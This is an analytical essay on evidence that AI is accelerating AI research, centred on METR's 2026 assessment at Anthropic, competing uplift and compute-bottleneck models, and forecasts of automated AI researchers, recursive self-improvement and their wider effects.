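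Developers could also let AI reviewers provide the reward. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the AI reviews identified many of the faults in the agents' papers, even though the agents could not repair them. If such reviews were a reliable way to distinguish good research from bad, developers could train agents on them. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the reviewers might reject everything. Giving them the two original human papers, with the authors' names removed, would be an easy first test.

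## How much AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies

If an agent writes most of a company's code, the next model might arrive months earlier, or researchers might still have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same chips. Finding out which requires comparing successive models over time, including models the company never releases. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and its findings are the main reason some forecasters now expect automated research in 2027.

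### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team relied on records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models.

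Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

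The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, in which case part of the rise is an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

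Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Its benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the newest scores are less reliable.

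### How much of it METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more when progress first picked up in late 2025. METR calls this judgement very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

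AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs of this. So the speed-up METR describes comes mostly from people working with AI. This fits the failures of agents left to do research alone, because a tool that lets someone test ten ideas in a week is useful even if a person still has to judge which ideas are good.

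Progress can also accelerate because people find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, because they first appeared in 2024, well before the change METR found. But another new method could have contributed, and outsiders might not know about it.

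### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also removed the evidence that led METR to rule out training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

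The redactions make the cause of the acceleration harder to check than its size. Readers can compare the AECI result with public benchmarks, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure, and METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Full publication might not settle the cause, since METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public also cannot see which bottlenecks METR examined.

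METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

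### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August but put it below twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

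METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic, which was by then preparing to sell shares to the public, said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a dramatic acceleration. An amended filing on 10 November said that it had done so. Expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, since Anthropic could have made it even if progress in November were still well short of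 double speed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further and concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### From twice as fast to 1.7x

To forecast automated research, the AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI, because only that part should grow as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7x. METR's published figures lead to the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, and AI's share of the extra is 80%:

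1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Dividing the speed-up by multiplication instead of addition makes little difference, since 1.9^0.8 is 1.67. The inputs matter much more than the method:

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (would not surprise METR) | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models included) | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| 1.9x (METR's main analysis) | 1.72x | 1.45x |
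| 3x (would not surprise METR) | 2.60x | 2.00x |

A 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%.

### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, using five simple calculations and their full model:

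| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
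| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The automation method uses a graph Anthropic published of the share of its research tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend until AI did the work. They did not account for AI speeding up the trend, so the true date could be earlier, but the method also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the others.

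Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now seems to increase uplift by a larger factor than before. The calculation based on the index extends this trend and gives December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, or July if AI did almost nothing for research a year ago. The second date is earlier because the whole speed-up would then have happened within a year, making the trend steeper.

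Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating progress through better software, without faster growth in chips. This is one of the main claims sceptics doubt, so the model's estimate of how fast events might move is mostly useful to people who already accept that assumption.

The mid-2028 date is based on the growth in staff's self-reported productivity. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious, but also that staff may exaggerate.

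The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for further automation along the way. Its forecast moves later if the simulations must also match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. The speed-up grows more slowly in a simulation that goes from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November than in a typical one that only has to reach 1.7x.

The agreement among the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use the same few facts about Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

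The filter also takes the 1.7x speed-up as given. Someone who trusted the August model would start with odds of at least 24 to 1 against a speed-up that large. They would give it an even chance only if METR's findings were at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one. If the findings were five times as likely, the chance would be about 17%. The forecasters instead concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable because it relied on many guesses. But if the model was wrong, a filtered version of it is a doubtful guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues published within a week of METR's report and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

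### Why researchers must speed up more than progress does

How much AI boosts a worker's productivity is easy to confuse with how much it speeds up AI progress. OpenAI warned in September that its overall progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in how much code its researchers write and how many experiments they run. Ryan Greenblatt explains why with a simple model, published by Redwood Research in spring 2026.

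Greenblatt measures uplift by how much faster a company's staff would have to do everything, from coding to meetings, to get as much done without AI. If they would need to do four hours' work in every hour, the uplift is 4x. A 4x uplift gets far more done than hiring four times as many people would, because a larger team has to coordinate and some work can't be divided.

Better algorithms require both labour and chips to run experiments on. If *L* is the uplift and *C* is the computing power for experiments relative to its normal level, algorithms improve faster by a factor of

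*A* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up. Overall progress therefore accelerates by

(2/3) × *A* + 1/3

With no extra chips, an uplift of 4x makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic at the time was an uplift of 1.55x, which makes overall progress only 1.18 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7x for overall progress requires an uplift of about 3.7x.

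The exponents are uncertain and make a large difference. Greenblatt thought 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for chips was somewhat plausible, and so was the reverse. The 1.7x would require an uplift of 2.8x in the first case and 11x in the second. The more research depends on chips, the more AI has to help researchers to produce a given speed-up.

People also disagree about the uplift needed to double the pace of progress:

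| Source | Uplift needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's model | about 5x |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt understood it | about 8x |
| Cotra | about 10x |
| Anthropic, in the Claude Mythos Preview system card | about 40x |

Anthropic's staff survey had put the uplift at 4x, and the company said doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which gives its figure of about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this figure, and Anthropic had not published its reasoning. A company that expects to need a 40x uplift will be less alarmed by a large uplift than one that expects to need 5x.

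Greenblatt had said in the spring that a real 4x uplift would shorten his median for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years, and his median for AI matching people at AI research from five years to about two and a half. If the 80% figure is right, METR's result implies an uplift close to that. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as usual.

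### Cotra's tenfold researchers

Cotra's estimate is higher than Greenblatt's mainly because she allows for discoveries getting harder. Like Greenblatt, she assumes that doubling overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that, or roughly 4x to 9x.

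This would be enough to double the pace of progress at first but not to sustain it, because researchers who work through the easy ideas faster also reach the hard ones sooner. Suppose research effort previously had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. To sustain 2.5 times that pace, effort would have to grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, each year. If hiring and new chips still only double it, AI has to supply a further 2.8-fold increase each year. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress would be about 10x, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

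In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra thought this matched the calculation surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report had too small a sample, answer options that were too coarse and a poor framing, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

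A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with the estimates from spring. If uplift was 1.55x in spring, as Greenblatt guessed, the amount AI adds (uplift minus one) would have had to grow from 0.55 to 9 in about six months, doubling every six weeks. Kokotajlo's median doubling time in August was five months. Either the spring estimate was much too low, or growth was extraordinarily fast, or researchers are not working at ten times their former speed.

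Cotra suggests imagining that each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched this speed-up by hiring any number of people. If such a speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though that also depends on steps beyond automated research. Even a much smaller true speed-up would be well above most outside estimates from earlier in the year.

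### Could extra chips explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and published an explanation of how a large uplift could account for them, but he changed his mind on 22 November. One of the main objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

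If a company doubles its experimental computing power relative to the trend and changes nothing else, Greenblatt's formula gives

(2/3) × 2^0.45 + 1/3 ≈ 1.24

That accounts for a sizeable part of a 1.9-fold acceleration, without any help from AI. Tadepalli also thinks an increase is very likely. When AI lets researchers try more ideas, each researcher can make good use of more chips, so a sensible company would move chips towards experiments.

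Extra chips also greatly reduce the uplift needed to explain METR's result. These figures come from the same formula and assume that uplift and experimental computing power account for all of the acceleration:

| Acceleration to explain | Uplift needed, chips on trend | Uplift needed, twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.4x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 4.7x | 2.7x |

An uplift of 2.7x is easy to believe, since it is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x for researchers at Anthropic in the second quarter. With twice the usual chips for experiments, METR's main result would require far less than a tenfold speed-up.

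Tadepalli concludes that experimental computing power probably matters about as much as AI uplift, but the formula doesn't quite support that. In the example with a 2.7x uplift, AI alone would speed up progress by about 1.48x and the chips alone by 1.24x, so AI contributes about twice as much. Combining them adds a small further gain, because faster researchers make better use of the chips. AI would still be the largest cause of the speedup, but its effect would be nearer 1.5x than 1.7x.

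METR's staff may have seen figures for experimental computing power before they settled on 80%, which would make the objection weaker than it looks from outside, but the redactions make it impossible to tell. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. For forecasting, that part should still be attributed to the extra chips, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on a source of acceleration that grows as AI improves.

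### What would researchers give up?

In his other main argument, Tadepalli tests large uplift figures by working out what they imply. In the earlier explanation, he found that an uplift of 7x was enough for an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6x. Greenblatt's formula alone gives 2.3x, so his lower figure presumably allows for discoveries getting harder, as Cotra's does.

If each researcher works seven times as fast with AI, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This assumes that a team's speed rises only with the square root of its size, so cutting the staff to one in 49 would make research seven times slower, as losing the AI would. Similarly, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing the AI. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would make either choice.

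Cotra, who compares a large uplift to time passing faster, likewise argues that it is worth more than an enormous number of extra staff. She accepts that an uplift this large may have happened, while Tadepalli thinks it too strange to believe. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by asking its researchers whether they would rather lose the uplift or the extra staff.

OpenAI has asked its own. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, the answer about staff gives an uplift of

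1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.29

and the answer about computing power gives

0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34

The two answers agree closely, although the questions involved very different sacrifices. An uplift of 1.3x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.10x to 1.12x, so Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high. He expects the true uplift to be slightly above 1.3x.

The survey is less damaging than this suggests, because OpenAI asked how much the latest AI adds compared with GPT-5.2, not compared with no AI. The total uplift should therefore also include GPT-5.2's contribution. Anthropic's heaviest coding users reported a median uplift of 1.25x in September 2025. If GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's researchers about as much, their total uplift would be around 1.6x to 1.7x, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. GPT-5.2 would have had to provide about 2.8x by itself to bring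 the total to 3.7x, the uplift that matches the AI Futures Project's figure.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers are different groups, and Anthropic's models may be better at research. People may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically, which would lower the answer about staff. Still, a question about giving something up is harder to answer carelessly than one asking for a multiple. Tadepalli notes that someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". With AI, he wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours, when it would have taken about a week without it. That is a fivefold speed-up, but he does not believe that AI speeds up all his work by nearly that much.

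### Google's return

If AI assistance were already the main factor in which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should fall steadily further behind. Tadepalli had expected this to happen to Google DeepMind. Six months earlier, he writes, its public counterpart to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro was the far weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash. By November its Gemini 4 models were competitive again. Google's published results on research automation were also closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

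This counts against the idea that Anthropic's advantage in automated research has made it impossible for competitors to catch up. It is weaker evidence about how fast Anthropic is progressing. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because competitors can see which abilities are possible and sometimes learn how others achieved them. Google may also still be behind on unreleased models, as Tadepalli accepts. Since METR had no comparable access to Google, nobody outside the company can say whether its researchers had sped up.

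If AI's contribution is closer to the 1.2x that OpenAI's survey suggests than to 1.7x, Anthropic in November had only reached the point where one version of the AI Futures Project's filtered model places it in May, and the main reason for moving the forecast into 2027 would disappear. In August, before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

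## From automated research to AI that outperforms experts in every field

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) only has to be good at AI research. It could be a poor lawyer or doctor, so forecasters must also estimate the time from a SAR to AI that beats top experts at almost everything (TED-AI). In short-timeline forecasts, this step often takes less than a year.

Short-timeline forecasters allow little time between these milestones because they expect a feedback loop. Automated researchers would build a better AI system, which would do better research and finish its own successor sooner. This software loop is quick because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Forethought, a research group, also considers two hardware loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them.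 Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50%, if nobody deliberately slows it down.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Feedback alone doesn't make progress accelerate. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, but steady progress in chips has taken more and more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing.

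Once AI does all the research, and if computing power is fixed, the pace of progress depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

As an example, assume that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Discoveries also get harder, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes

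2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 17 months | 2.5 years | 15.5 years |
| Time to become 1,024 times as efficient | 20 months | 5 years | 511 years |

With *r* = 2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than 21 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this extreme case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The acceleration would stop before then, because by the 21st doubling the company would have about four hours to invent, train and test each improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each loop to approach zero rapidly. A minimum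 time per loop would still allow enormous progress. If no doubling could take less than a month, the company in the example would reach that limit after six doublings, and its efficiency would then multiply by about 4,000 every year.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough estimate of *r*. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold, so research effort has grown perhaps threefold. Estimates of the growth in software efficiency, across the whole process of building a model, include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. These give

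log 3.5 / log 3 ≈ 1.1

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

Both estimates of *r* are above 1, but in those years companies were also adding chips for experiments. If the supply of chips stops growing, extra researchers help less. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort only 1.46-fold. To compensate, *r* would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The lower estimate is well below that and the higher one is above it, so the outcome may depend on a growth rate for which researchers' estimates span a threefold range.

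### The speed-ups in AI 2027

For the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much each kind of AI would speed up the work. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
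|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | | April 2028 |

TED-AI would fall somewhere between the SAR and superintelligence. The four-year estimate for getting from the superhuman coder to the SAR leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. It averages over several possibilities. If the coder only lacks suitable practice tasks, people might need about two years to build them. If the practice takes much more computing power, or if research skill requires a new scientific idea, they might need about five years.

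A short calculation reproduces the compression. If the speed-up rises from *a* to *b* by a steady proportion as the work proceeds, then work that would take people *T* years takes

*T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

The 19 years shrink to 3.6 months and the 95 years to 1.9 months, so more than a century of human research takes less than six months. The forecasters' simulation gives about nine months because it includes the chance of much longer waits. They were very unsure how long humans would take, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate. For superintelligence, the range of dates extends beyond 2100.

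The largest speed-ups are the hardest to believe. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up when chips are scarce. It would have to make four improvements, each remarkable on its own: choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

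### Davidson's three links

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, many people took this as evidence that automated research would arrive sooner. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) argued that it also made an intelligence explosion more likely once research is automated, though by a smaller margin. Davidson divided the feedback loop between AI and research into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of a loop is the product of its links, so a weak link can offset a strong one.

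Davidson revised his view of the first link most, calling it "much stronger than I thought". If METR is right, the labour that AI supplies at Anthropic grew very quickly, while capability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected that much extra labour to require a much larger rise in capability.

Davidson now thinks the link from labour to total effort is only slightly stronger than he had believed, because chips for experiments could still become the limit. He also slightly raised his estimate of the link from effort to capability. METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which suggests to him that progress had become somewhat easier.

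This poses some difficulty for people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed with little extra labour from AI, each unit of effort must have produced more than expected, which also strengthens the loop. Davidson allows one exception, if hiring or the growth in computing power for experiments also sped up a lot. Tadepalli thinks the growth in computing power very likely did.

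Davidson concludes that the loop could lead to accelerating progress or fail to, and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He adds that automating research would make progress much faster even if the pace never increased again. In an earlier version of the post, he estimated this one-off speed-up at two to three times.

### Could chips for experiments become the limit?

Some economists think more research labour is of little use without more computing power, and vice versa. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace one with the other, but their results were inconclusive.

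A more general version of Greenblatt's formula illustrates what is at stake. If *L* is the uplift to researchers and the chips stay on trend, algorithms improve faster by a factor of

(0.55 × *L*^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is for labour to make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt's formula is the case where ρ approaches 0.

| Can labour replace chips? | Uplift needed for overall progress to be 1.7x as fast | Speed-up of algorithms at 100x uplift | Highest possible speed-up |
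|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | impossible | 1x | 1x |
| With great difficulty (ρ = −1) | 15x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| With some difficulty (ρ = −0.4) | 4.5x | 4.7x | 7.4x |
| Fairly easily (ρ = 0) | 3.7x | 12.6x | no limit |

If AI did make Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast with chips on trend, labour must be able to replace chips to some extent, and ρ = −1 looks unlikely because it requires a 15-fold uplift. But the same evidence can hardly distinguish ρ = −0.4 from ρ = 0, because the uplifts they require, 4.5x and 3.7x, are both believable. These two values of ρ lead to very different futures. At ρ = −0.4, the speed-up has a ceiling of 7.4x, so the 114 years of human research that *AI 2027* puts between a SAR and superintelligence would take at least 15 years.

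This is roughly Davidson's view. He thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme position, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also starts growing faster. They don't test the more moderate position, which he finds more plausible, that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. His first version, on 12 November, said the evidence "rules out" strong bottleneck views that he had seen economists endorse. He softened this six days later, and the new wording is safer because AI's share of the acceleration is so uncertain.

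A formula of this kind may also be too pessimistic, because it treats better researchers as if they were only faster. An AI with much better research taste could learn more from each experiment and so exceed the formula's ceiling. But some algorithms may work, or show their value, only in very large training runs. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, however good the researchers were.

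Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for the loop to stall. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 10 times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient makes the whole just under twice as efficient. Overall efficiency would rise quickly at first but could not go beyond double unless AI learned to improve the other part as well. They expect such growth spurts, with the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

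### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Two months before he compared benchmark horizons with real work, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, as part of a broader argument, that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the rest of Naam's argument: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress will need exponentially more chips and money, and AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

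Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to chart the loop's strength, but they estimate a much smaller shortfall than Naam does. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% a point. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with the factor of four needed to sustain the loop.

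The estimated gain per point depends heavily on whose account of uplift you accept. Anthropic gained about 29 points in the year from October 2025 on its own index, which has a similar scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5, so OpenAI's latest models were probably 10 to 20 points ahead of GPT-5.2 when the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep them.

| Evidence | Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain per point |
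|---|---|---|
| Needed for the loop to sustain itself | | 15% |
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | | 9% |
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | 12x over 29 points | 9% |
| Uplift implied by a 1.7x acceleration | 3.7x over 29 points | 5% |
| OpenAI's survey | 1.3x over 10 to 20 points | 1% to 3% |

OpenAI's survey implies that the loop is 5 to 11 times too weak, which is close to Naam's range even though his essay came out before the survey. The loop would fall short of the threshold even at the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, a figure few outsiders believe. The figures in the Anthropic rows are also slightly too high because they assume that AI gave no help at the start of the year.

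So Naam is probably right that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in autumn 2026, but it is much less clear that it won't do so soon. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and a one-year average would hide any recent jump. The threshold would also be lower if effort produces more progress than they assumed, as Davidson now suspects. All these figures come from a period when people still did part of the work. If waiting for people is holding the agents back, removing the last human step could raise the gain sharply. In a staff note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

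The claim that AI progress was not accelerating has held up least well, since METR's assessment and Epoch AI's curve-fitting both suggest that it was. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also summarises, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their finding supports Naam's argument about resources, but rising costs would stop the loop only if they rose faster than AI's ability to do the work. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

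### Fields beyond AI research

A loop strong enough to produce superhuman AI researchers might still not produce superhuman lawyers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, and Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from AI research to other fields. People with long timelines usually doubt that skill in AI research will carry over to everything else, because other fields depend on data that AI companies don't have and on work whose success is hard to judge. The report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

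Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving only slowly at running a hospital ward, for lack of records showing which decisions had worked.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Until recently he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at. AI has done little so far to open up new fields of mathematics, and mathematicians also want to understand why something is true. But AI companies mostly want to know whether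 a new training recipe produces a better model, so persistence and a wide knowledge of old ideas may be enough.

The comparison with mathematics makes a good case that AI research can be automated, because a company can run the recipe and see whether it works. The case is weaker for law, management or medicine. For those fields, short-timeline forecasters have to rely on automated researchers inventing ways to learn from much less data, as Cotra expects them to. People become experts from a few decades of experience, so such methods must be possible in principle, but nobody knows how hard they are to find. The fast forecasts assume that a SAR would find them in months, as it would solve other research problems.

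### Capability and its effect on the world

Even TED-AI would not transform the world on the day it arrived. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A person can believe the first two and doubt the third.

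Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) come close to that position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. One of their examples is medicine, where clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If a new drug took four years to discover and six to test, AI that made discovery instant would still leave a six-year wait. But Kapoor and colleagues note that regulators could change the testing rules, for instance by allowing more simulation.

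Programming is an early case. Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies ship software moderately faster, but they still need programmers, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. He expects the same in other professions, because people will keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. The experience of programmers is good evidence about the first few years of a technology that still needs supervision, but weaker evidence about TED-AI, which by definition could do most of the in-between work too.

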